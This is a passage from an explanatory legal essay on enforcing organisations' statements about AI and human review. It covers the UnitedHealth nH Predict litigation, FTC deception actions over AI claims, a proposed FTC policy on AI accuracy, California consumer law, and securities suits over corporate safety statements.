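US courts generally read into every contract a promise of good faith and fair dealing, called the implied covenant. It bars a party from undermining the bargain while technically following the contract's wording. An insurer that sends every denial to a physician for review, but sets a quota that makes real review impossible, would be an obvious target for a suit under this covenant.

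UnitedHealth says that this claim fails because an express term already covers the conduct in dispute, and because it did not "unjustifiably hinder" the members' performance of the contract. The objection has some force. The members hardly need the covenant if physicians did not make the decisions, because they can sue for breach of the express term. If physicians did make them, the covenant claim comes close to a challenge to the fairness of the reviews, which resembles the bad-faith claim that the judge dismissed. The covenant claim is most useful where a physician formally decides but the company has arranged matters so that her judgment cannot affect the result. It is unclear how far the judge's clarification allows such a claim.

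### Two ways to measure the loss

The members say they paid for a plan in which doctors decide and received one in which software does. Danas described the loss as the difference in value between the two plans, and wrote that a court could calculate it without deciding whether any particular denial was correct. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the members' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, write that the members also seek, as an alternative, compensation for losses that the breaches caused. The most obvious is the care that UnitedHealth refused to pay for.

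These theories can produce very different sums. In an invented example, a plan costs $600 a year, and an expert concludes that it is worth 10% less without the promised review. The insurer also refuses some members 20 days of nursing care at $400 a day.

| Member | Overpayment for the year | Denied benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $50 a month, never had a denial | $60 | $0 |
| Pays $50 a month; a proper review would have approved 15 of the 20 days | $60 | $6,000 |
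| Pays no premium; a proper review would have approved 15 of the 20 days | $0 | $6,000 |
| Pays $50 a month; a proper review would also have refused all 20 days | $60 | $0 |

The overpayment theory suits a class action because it needs no medical evidence about individuals. The invented insurer would owe 100,000 paying members a total of $6 million, even if its software had never wrongly refused anyone care. But a seriously harmed member would recover very little, and a member who paid no premium would recover nothing. Many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium, as UnitedHealth Group points out in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The 10% is also hard to prove, because insurers do not sell otherwise identical plans with and without decisions by physicians.

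The denied-benefits theory is closer to what people would regard as the harm, but it has two legal weaknesses. A court would have to decide how many days each patient should have received, the same inquiry that led the judge to dismiss the unjust-enrichment claim. And because the answer depends on each patient's medical records, the members would find it harder to persuade the court to treat them as a class.

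### The filed-rate defense

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add another defense against the overpayment theory, the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents customers from using a private lawsuit to challenge a price that a regulator has approved. For example, a customer generally cannot recover part of an electricity bill by arguing that the regulator would have approved a lower rate if the utility had told it the truth.

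Each year a Medicare Advantage insurer submits a bid to CMS with its projected monthly cost per member, and CMS compares the bid with a benchmark for the area. If the approved amount is above the benchmark, members' premiums or other sources cover the excess. If it is below, part of the difference goes back to the government and the rest pays for extra benefits. UnitedHealth says the members' lawyers revealed a new theory in April 2026, that the company had obtained inflated rates by misstating to CMS how much care its members would use. To calculate damages on that theory, a court would have to work out what CMS should have approved, which the company says the doctrine forbids.

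Riebel and colleagues reply that the members have claimed overpayment since their first complaint in 2023 and that UnitedHealth raised the defense far too late. They also dispute that it applies. Some courts distinguish challenging an approved price from complaining that the insurer charged that price but failed to deliver what it promised in return. In a 2023 case against another insurer, Illinois Farmers, Judge Tunheim himself declined to apply the doctrine to practices the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator.

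The members would have a safer claim if they accepted the approved premium as correct and asked only for the value of the missing review. A theory that depends on what UnitedHealth told CMS about its costs is much more exposed to the filed-rate defense. Even the safer claim may not avoid that defense, because UnitedHealth argues that a "filed rate" includes the approved service as well as the price. If that is right, what the company told CMS about its review process could matter a great deal.

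On September 1, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Three days later, the company filed an answer that included it. The court has not decided whether the defense limits what the members can recover.

### Where the case stands

The court has not yet certified a class. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the members until December 31 to ask for certification. At the September hearing, the court moved their deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and required the parties to propose other changes. Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order dated September 18, so the December deadline may have changed too.

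The parties had taken no depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) when UnitedHealth filed its August motion. The company said then that the trial was more than eighteen months away, which means 2028 at the earliest. It also maintains that a jury should not hear these claims. The court has ordered broad disclosure about the company's claims processes.

UnitedHealth still argues that federal law preempts the contract claims. It could raise this argument on appeal after a final judgment, and a decision in its favor would end the case regardless of the evidence about nH Predict.

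### Cigna and Humana

The members suing Cigna over PxDx, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, rely on a similar sentence but sue under the federal statute ERISA. ERISA displaces most state-law claims about employer plans, but it lets members claim the benefits due to them and enforce the plan's terms. Because their right to enforce the plan is federal, the Cigna members don't need a state contract claim that survives preemption.

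Suing under ERISA has drawbacks for members. Employer plans often give the administrator discretion to interpret the terms, and courts then defer to any reasonable reading, although the court rejected Cigna's reading of the medical-director passage despite this deference. In an ordinary insurance dispute, courts usually resolve unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, which should help the UnitedHealth members if the sentence they rely on proves ambiguous. ERISA also limits what members can recover. They can obtain unpaid benefits or an order to review a claim properly, but generally not compensation for an illness that got worse in the meantime.

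Cigna's wording is narrower than UnitedHealth's, since a nurse's decision would not satisfy it. UnitedHealth's sentence leaves more room for argument about who may decide, but it also states what the decision should be based on. Neither court has decided what the reviewers did. In the Cigna case, an April 2026 *Minute Order* (2026) scheduled written arguments on class certification through February 2027, and the parties later proposed starting them two weeks later than scheduled.

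Members of Medicare Advantage plans run by Humana, another large insurer, sued over nH Predict in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023 (*Barrows v. Humana*). The same preemption clause applies to Humana's plans, so Judge Tunheim's reasoning would help these members only if their own plan documents contain a term that a court can check without judging coverage. The Kentucky court is also in a different federal circuit and need not follow the Minnesota ruling. Two insurers could use the same program in the same way and face different liability because one of them described its reviewers more precisely.

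### People who have no contract

Contract law mainly protects the parties to the contract. A daughter who paid for her father's nursing home after his insurer denied coverage, or a nursing home that was never paid, normally cannot sue on his insurance policy. The father may be able to assign his rights to the nursing home, but UnitedHealth pleads that members who assigned their benefits can no longer sue over them.

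The main exception covers third-party beneficiaries, people whom the parties intended to benefit from a promise, but it is narrower than it sounds. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), employees of Walmart's foreign suppliers sued over poor working conditions. Walmart's supply contracts included a code of labor standards and said that the company could inspect factories. The workers argued that Walmart had promised its suppliers to monitor compliance, and that the promise was for the workers' benefit. A federal appeals court held that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised the suppliers that it would, so the workers had no promise to enforce.

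The same problem would arise with many contracts for AI tools. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program under a contract that says the vendor "may test the program's accuracy at any time". A patient harmed by the program could not enforce that clause, because it does not require the vendor to test anything. The patient would have a better argument if the vendor had agreed to test the program every year "to protect the hospital's patients". However, commercial contracts often state that they give no rights to anyone except the parties, and such a term would probably defeat the patient's claim.

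### Arbitration and next year's wording

A person with a good contract claim may still be unable to bring it in court. Many consumer and employment contracts prohibit class actions and require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Few people would arbitrate alone over the $60 overpayment in the example above, though a member with $6,000 in unpaid bills might. Some states restrict arbitration clauses in insurance policies, and UnitedHealth does not list arbitration among its defenses in *Lokken*.

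Insurers can also change the sentence. Medicare Advantage plans issue a new evidence of coverage each year, and an insurer could write in next year's version that staff make decisions "with the assistance of software", or not mention staff at all. CMS controls much of the document's content, which limits what an insurer can change. The federal regulation on who reviews denials would still apply. But members would lose the written term that allowed *Lokken* to proceed, and enforcing the regulation would be left mostly to CMS.

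## Using consumer protection law when there is no contract

A company can be liable for a false statement about its use of AI even if the statement is not in any contract. Suppose a for-profit clinic chain says on its website, "A radiologist checks every scan our AI reads," but its radiologists look only at the scans the software flags. If the patients' agreements with the chain do not mention radiologists, a claim for breach of contract would probably fail. The FTC or a state attorney general could still act against the chain for deception, and some patients could sue under state law.

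### What the FTC has to prove

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A claim is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The clinics' sentence meets the first condition fairly easily. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so the chain would have to show that patients don't care who checks their scans.

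The FTC does not need a contract, because the violation is the misleading statement rather than a failure to perform. It also does not have to prove intent, so the chain could not defend itself by showing that its marketing staff sincerely believed the sentence. The FTC can act before any patient has lost money, because a claim only has to be likely to mislead. These requirements are light partly because the usual remedy is an order to stop.

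The FTC holds that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. An accuracy figure can therefore be deceptive if the company never tested the product, even if nobody shows that the figure is wrong.

The FTC has little authority over some organizations. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most insurance regulation to the states, so the FTC is unlikely to enforce UnitedHealth's statement about physicians. The FTC also generally lacks authority over genuine nonprofits, including many hospitals.

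### How privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC first applied this law to voluntary online policies in the late 1990s. GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, told people signing up that it would not share details such as their income and occupation without permission. In 1998 the FTC alleged that GeoCities had disclosed these details to outside marketers. No general federal statute required GeoCities to have a privacy policy, but the FTC treated the policy like any other claim made to consumers. GeoCities settled without admitting the allegations and accepted an order not to misrepresent how it used personal data.

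In 2002, the FTC settled a case against the drug maker Eli Lilly over an accidental disclosure. Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine, including the antidepressant Prozac. An employee announced the end of the service in a message that showed all 669 subscribers' addresses to every recipient. The FTC alleged that Lilly's privacy assurances were deceptive because the company had not adequately trained and supervised its staff. It treated a promise of confidentiality as a claim that the company took reasonable steps to keep information confidential. By the same reasoning, "Physicians oversee our software" would imply that the company has assigned physicians to oversee it and given them time to do so.

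Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised not to share customers' data, then rented it to marketers. It also rewrote its policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. In 2004 the FTC alleged that this retroactive change was an unfair practice and a separate violation of Section 5. A clause reserving the right to amend a policy may therefore not protect a company that applies the changes to data it has already collected.

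Nearly all of these cases settled, so courts have had few chances to test the FTC's interpretation. Lawyers advising companies still study the orders much as they would precedents.

### From a broken promise to a penalty

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains a consent order instead. Each violation of that order can cost the company up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

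The FTC took both steps against Facebook. In 2011 it alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. Facebook paid nothing but accepted an order, finalized in 2012, that barred it from misrepresenting users' control over their data. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by giving app developers data about users' friends despite the friends' privacy settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, create a privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

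The maximum penalty depends heavily on how many violations the court counts. If the invented clinics were under an order and then emailed their false sentence to 10,000 patients, a court that counted each email separately could in theory impose about $531 million. Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum. In a 1981 case against Reader's Digest, a federal appeals court counted almost 18 million mailings as separate violations but upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

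An order also makes the next violation easier to prove. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) describes orders that require three marketing companies to keep any test or study that contradicts their advertising, and any records that show a failure to comply. The FTC can demand records and sworn reports on ten days' notice, and its staff may pose as customers. But the FTC and the Justice Department decide whether to enforce an order. A customer who discovers a violation can report it but cannot sue to enforce the order.

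### Comparing AI claims with performance

The FTC has applied ordinary deception law to what companies say about their AI products. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases of "AI washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI, between 2024 and May 2026. In several, the FTC compared the claim with the product's performance.

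Workado sold a program meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Even perfect accuracy on academic writing would not have supported a claim about all types of text. In testing, the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

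Workado paid no money. The order lasts 20 years and allows the company to make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This disclosure is a useful remedy for accuracy figures because outsiders can check whether the test resembled their intended use.

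In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, had falsely claimed that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials increased the sensitivity, the scanners reportedly had a "50% false alarm rate". The FTC doesn't specify whether this means that half of the alarms were false or that half of the people without weapons set one off. Evolv later introduced another setting to catch more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some and might require extra staff.

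The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' performance and let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted for the case, but one objected to the cancellation right (Holyoak, 2024). That right was probably the most valuable part of the settlement for the schools, since Evolv's contracts generally lasted several years.

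Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold local businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. They said its AI picked up relevant conversations from phones and other smart devices, and that consumers had opted in. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. It added that collecting the recordings without proper consent would also have been illegal. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 to compensate customers, and the orders became final in August 2026.

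### Why the FTC often recovers little money

Cox's customers will get money because the firms settled. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had long used to obtain refunds in federal court authorizes only injunctions. DLA Piper explains that to get refunds in a case based on Section 5 alone, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then bring a second action in federal court. There it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that published an outdated accuracy figure in good faith might therefore have to correct it but owe its customers nothing.

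The administrative route has become less secure as well. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court vacated an in-house FTC order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. PPC Land notes that the ruling does not obviously affect negotiated settlements. But it may weaken the FTC's bargaining position, because a company that refuses to settle now has a better chance of defeating an in-house order.

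### The Rytr reversal

The FTC can also cancel an order it has obtained. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a tool for generating customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool was unfair and gave subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering such a service. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

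The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing, that Rytr knew customers were breaking the law, or that anyone had published a false review produced by the tool. The commission also relied on President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr consented to setting the order aside, so neither party defended it.

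The legal criticism has some merit, since a review-writing tool has honest uses. But the result changed within a year, on the same facts. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* found only one or two similar reversals in the past two decades, and concluded that the FTC had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do.

That conclusion needs qualifying after the Cox case, although Cox's alleged deception was closer to selling a product that did not exist. Rytr was also an unusual target because the FTC had not accused it of lying about its own product. Commissioners from both parties supported the Evolv complaint, and the commission approved the Workado order unanimously under Ferguson. The FTC seems fairly likely to keep treating false claims that organizations make about their own AI as illegal, whoever runs the agency. It is much harder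 to predict whether the FTC will assign its limited staff to a particular claim.

### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend deception law to claims AI companies may never have written down. It concerns companies that steer their systems' answers toward undisclosed objectives. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to achieve what users want, within the limits of the technology. Consumers therefore expect answers intended to be accurate. On this reasoning, a company misleads consumers if it secretly trains a model to pursue another goal, even if it does so to comply with state law.

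Ordinary errors, or hallucinations, would not violate the policy, though a company could still get into trouble for misrepresenting how often they occur. A company could avoid liability by telling users clearly and persistently what its system prioritizes, but a line "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

The proposal also has a political purpose. It carries out an executive order by President Trump, and the FTC (2026) says Colorado's AI law appears to push companies to alter outputs for ideological reasons. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict with Section 5. Arnold & Porter notes that a state rule against discrimination can arguably coexist with an honest disclosure to users, in which case there would be no conflict.

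Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on civil liberties and technology, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that there is no neutral version of a language model for a developer to depart from, because turning a raw model into a usable product requires value judgments. Accuracy is easy to define for a program that diagnoses disease from labeled examples, but much harder to define for a chatbot's behavior as a whole. They also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They write that the government could not require a newspaper to carry a disclaimer about its ideology, and that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

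The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations also called for withdrawal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects to the idea that removing bias from a system deceives consumers. A lender that corrects its model for a biased pattern in old loan files may be making the model more accurate.

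Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, makes a narrower objection that may matter more in court. Under the 1983 policy statement, the FTC must find that a company made a claim. If an implied claim is not evident from the company's words, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understood the words that way. But the proposal attributes one implied claim to a whole industry. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) suggests that the policy would shift the burden to companies to rebut this expectation. That shift may describe negotiations with the FTC, but a policy statement does not bind courts, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in a contested case.

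The theory is hardly needed against a company that publishes a promise not to steer its model toward political ends and then breaks that promise, because that would be ordinary deception. If the FTC adopts the policy, its main effect on written commitments may be that companies publish more of them, describing their models' objectives to avoid liability. The policy statement was still a proposal in mid-October 2026, according to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026).

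### State attorneys general and private suits

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. A federal appeals court held this in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), and other courts have followed it. But every state has a consumer protection statute that its attorney general can enforce, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for a hospital AI product. Federal regulators of particular sectors have similar powers, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used against the savings app Hello Digit.

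Most state statutes also let consumers sue, though the terms vary. New York's allows a deceived consumer to recover actual losses or $50, whichever is greater. In federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, even if the statute sets a fixed amount of damages.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Unlike the FTC, they don't have to wait for a company to break an order first.

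Private plaintiffs face a stricter test. Until 2004 anyone could sue on behalf of the public, but that year California voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court interpreted this requirement fairly generously in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. It held that buyers had lost money if they relied on the label and would not otherwise have bought the locks, even if the locks worked perfectly.

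If the invented clinics were in California, a patient who paid $300 for a scan because of the sentence about radiologists could probably sue, but someone who read the sentence and went elsewhere could not. A patient whose insurer paid the whole bill would have trouble showing a loss of her own. The patient who paid $300 could recover at most that amount under this statute, because it provides for restitution and injunctions but not damages. If the software missed a tumor, she would need a different claim, such as negligence.

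Consumer protection law can also apply to insurers. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a policyholder to sue her insurer for allegedly advertising that it would pay claims promptly when it did not intend to pay their true value. Members of Medicare Advantage plans usually cannot bring such claims because federal law preempts them, and the state statutory claims against UnitedHealth failed for this reason.

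### Nike's statements about its factories

Companies often describe their conduct in press releases and open letters instead of advertisements. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the leading California decision on whether consumer law covers such statements. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating low pay and abuse at its suppliers' factories in Asia. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying among other things that the workers received at least the legal minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that these statements were false.

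Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate, where the First Amendment strongly protects speakers even when they make mistakes. The California Supreme Court disagreed, 4–3. It considered who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike was a seller addressing actual and potential buyers, and it was making factual statements about its own operations that it could check. The statements were therefore commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is false or misleading.

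The court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on the issue. Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to a labor-monitoring group, and it withheld its next public report on corporate responsibility. Kasky had claimed no loss of his own, so Proposition 64 would now bar him from bringing the same suit.

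The decision is useful because many commitments about AI describe how a company works, not what its product does. If the clinics' chief executive wrote to a newspaper insisting that radiologists check every scan, the letter could count as commercial speech even though it advertises nothing. Courts outside California are free to disagree. The dissenting judges also had a reasonable concern that Nike would face greater liability than its critics for similar mistakes.

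### Statements that consumers don't see or care about

A deception claim is harder to make if the organization was not addressing its customers. The Cox case shows that small businesses can count as consumers when they buy something. An internal manual or a confidential letter to a regulator is a weaker basis for a claim because it normally doesn't influence purchases, but it may still be good evidence that an advertisement was false.

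Publishing a statement does not make it material either. Suppose the clinics' research page says that engineers retrain the scan-reading software every three months, but they actually do it every five. Most patients would choose the same clinic anyway, unless the delay made the software noticeably worse. A hospital deciding whether to license the software might care a great deal, so the same sentence in a sales document for hospitals would be a much better basis for a case. The FTC's power over AI labs' safety pledges also depends partly on whom the pledges matter to, since the labs write them for governments and researchers as well as consumers.

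## Using securities law on statements made to investors

Investors may care about a commitment that customers would ignore. A pension fund buying shares in the invented clinic chain might want to know that engineers retrain its scan-reading software late, if the delay would lead hospitals to cancel their licenses for it. Securities law lets investors sue over false statements on such matters, whether they concern a company's safety, ethics, software or profits.

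### What investors must prove under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers statements in speeches and on websites as well as in formal filings, and it applies to private companies that raise money from investors.

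A plaintiff must first identify a statement that was false or misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone is not enough. The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade.

Scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness, is often the hardest part of a claim. Investors must allege facts that make it at least as likely as any innocent explanation, usually without the company's files, because federal law suspends discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending. Many therefore depend on former employees, leaked documents or government investigations.

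Investors must also have relied on the statement, although few people read a company's safety policy before buying its shares. Higginbotham (2015) explains in *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.*, an appeals court opinion, how courts deal with this. If shares trade in a well-developed market, courts presume that the price reflects all public information, and so that anyone who paid it relied on the statement indirectly. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

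The last requirement is loss causation, which means the falsehood must have caused the investor's loss. To show this, plaintiffs usually point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out, because a recession or a bad quarter might otherwise explain the loss.

The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. It can also bring some charges for negligence alone against a company that misleads investors while selling them securities.

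### Section 11 and its damages formula

Section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, covers only registration statements but is much easier for investors to use. They don't have to prove scienter and usually don't have to prove reliance. Directors and underwriters (the banks that help sell the shares) can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company that issued the shares cannot.

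The statute also sets how courts calculate damages. Suppose an insurer first sells its shares to the public at $20 a share, and its registration statement falsely says that a physician reviews every denial. The shares are worth $12 on the day investors sue.

| What the investor did | Damages per share |
|---|---|
| Bought at $20 and still holds the shares | $8 |
| Bought at $20 and sold at $15 before the suit | $5 |
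| Bought at $20 and sold at $16 during the suit | $4 |
| Bought later at $26 and still holds the shares | $8, because the formula ignores anything paid above the offering price |

The insurer can reduce these amounts by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If $5 of the $8 came from a general drop in insurance shares, the first investor would recover $3. Under Rule 10b-5, she would have to prove that the misstatement caused the $3 loss.

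Investors must also show that they bought shares issued under the registration statement they are challenging. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). People who bought on the open market can find this nearly impossible to prove if unregistered shares were trading there too.

### Promises about the future

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 has a safe harbor that protects companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. A company can use it by labeling the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

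"Outside experts will test every new model" would probably qualify as a plan for future operations, but "Outside experts have tested every model" would not, because it describes the past. Warning about a risk also helps a company little once the risk has occurred, as when it warns that tests "may be delayed" after it has already canceled them.

The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, so an AI lab going public cannot use it for the promises in its registration statement. The lab can still argue, under an older judge-made rule, that specific warnings kept a prediction from misleading anyone. The safe harbor also doesn't apply to suits by the SEC.

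### Codes and policies that were too general

Many investor suits concern a company's own standards. Hewlett-Packard promoted a revised code of ethics after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators had spied on directors and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly supported the code. In 2010 he resigned after an inquiry into a harassment complaint found that he had broken it, and the share price fell. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected the investors' suit in 2017. It considered the code "inherently aspirational" and noted that SEC rules call for companies to disclose such codes. It also reasoned that almost any misconduct could become securities fraud if publishing a code guaranteed that executives obeyed it.

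In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) reached a similar result for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Cigna had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare regulator CMS sent the company more than 75 notices about compliance failures. CMS then stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare members. Judge Cabranes held that a reasonable investor would not treat the company's statements as an assurance that it was complying, partly because Cigna had accompanied them with warnings that the rules were complex and changing.

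The investors also read a lot into that sentence. A company can have policies and still break the law, so Cigna's violations did not show that it had no policies. Cabranes contrasted the case with one against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar manufacturer that had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The Second Circuit had allowed that suit because those details gave investors more reason to believe the company was controlling its pollution.

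### Safety claims that survived

Massey Energy, a US coal company, pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges after a 2006 fire killed two miners. It then began telling investors that it put safety first. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Investors sued, and in 2012 the federal court for the Southern District of West Virginia denied the company's motion to dismiss (*In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*).

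The strongest evidence was the injury rate Massey had reported for 2009, which was 1.67 injuries leading to lost or restricted workdays per 200,000 hours worked. Five months after the explosion, Massey corrected the rate to 2.33, about 40% higher, and blamed "lapses in its reporting procedures". It had called this rate the industry's benchmark for safety and had told investors that a safe mine is a profitable one, which made it hard to argue that the figure was immaterial.

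The court found an intent to defraud (scienter) more plausible on the facts alleged, though it accepted that the directors might not have known about the reporting errors. Massey had promoted the rate for three years while a board committee received reports about safety violations. The company also argued that investors could have looked up its violations on the mine regulator's website. The court held that it could not decide at that stage whether the website had corrected the impression Massey gave. Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million.

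Investors who sued BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had mixed results. The judge in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (Ellison, 2012) found BP's general statements that safety was its top priority too vague to support a claim. But BP had also said it was making progress on the recommendations of the Baker Panel, which had reviewed its safety practices after a refinery explosion. The court could measure the claimed progress against those recommendations.

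BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico was even easier to compare with events, because it stated that the company and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day. According to the investors, the well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day, and after 49 days BP was recovering only 15,000. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. The judge found that the investors had adequately alleged these statements were false.

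He reached the same conclusion about BP's statement that it "does not tolerate retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns." The investors said BP had fired an engineer after he reported problems that its own ombudsman later confirmed. But by the time they sought to sue as a class, they were no longer relying on that statement.

The investors also complained that BP's global safety system allowed weaker rules in the Gulf than in Norway or Canada. Judge Ellison rejected this argument because BP had never said it would apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. The investors then made a better argument. As Higginbotham describes it, they alleged that BP had failed to mention that the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. A company could create a similar problem by advertising human review of its AI decisions without mentioning that its contractors'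 systems are exempt.

A conduct code can sometimes support a claim, as in the case against Signet, a jewelry retailer. Signet's codes described promotion on merit and a procedure for reporting harassment. Investors alleged that senior managers widely harassed women and made promotions depend on sex. In June 2019, three months after the *Cigna* decision, a New York federal court refused to end the case, according to Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of New York* (2019). Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, quotes the judge in its article *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* as writing that *Cigna* "did not purport to change the well-established law regarding materiality". Signet settled for $240 million in 2020.

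Specific wording explains most of the difference between these cases. Massey published a rate, BP published a recovery capacity, and Signet described how it handled promotions and complaints. Hewlett-Packard and Cigna mostly stated values or said they had policies. The extent of the misconduct probably mattered too, since Signet's investors alleged a pattern among managers, while Hewlett-Packard's case was about one executive. A recent scandal can make investors pay more attention to a company's reassurances, but Hewlett-Packard won even though it had also had one.

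Courts don't draw this line entirely consistently. The Massey court let investors challenge statements that safety was the "first priority every day", which the BP court would probably have dismissed. In another case, over BP's pipeline spills in Alaska, the Ninth Circuit let investors challenge specific statements about the spill and BP's compliance, but not the chief executive's claim of "world class corrosion monitoring and leak detection systems" (Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*).

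### SolarWinds and its security statement

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product, which gave them a way into customers' systems. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

The case came to depend on the Security Statement, a page on the company's website. Brown created and approved it, and SolarWinds posted it in late 2017 and gave it to customers, according to JD Supra. The page described strong password protections and good access controls. It also said SolarWinds "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", a widely used set of US government guidelines, as the National Law Review reports.

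The SEC had internal documents that suggested otherwise. SolarWinds had given its own security scores of 0 and 1 in some areas, according to Hobaugh (2024). Brown had been raising security problems since he joined the company in 2017. His internal presentations, as the SEC quoted them, described "access and privilege to critical systems/data" as "inappropriate".

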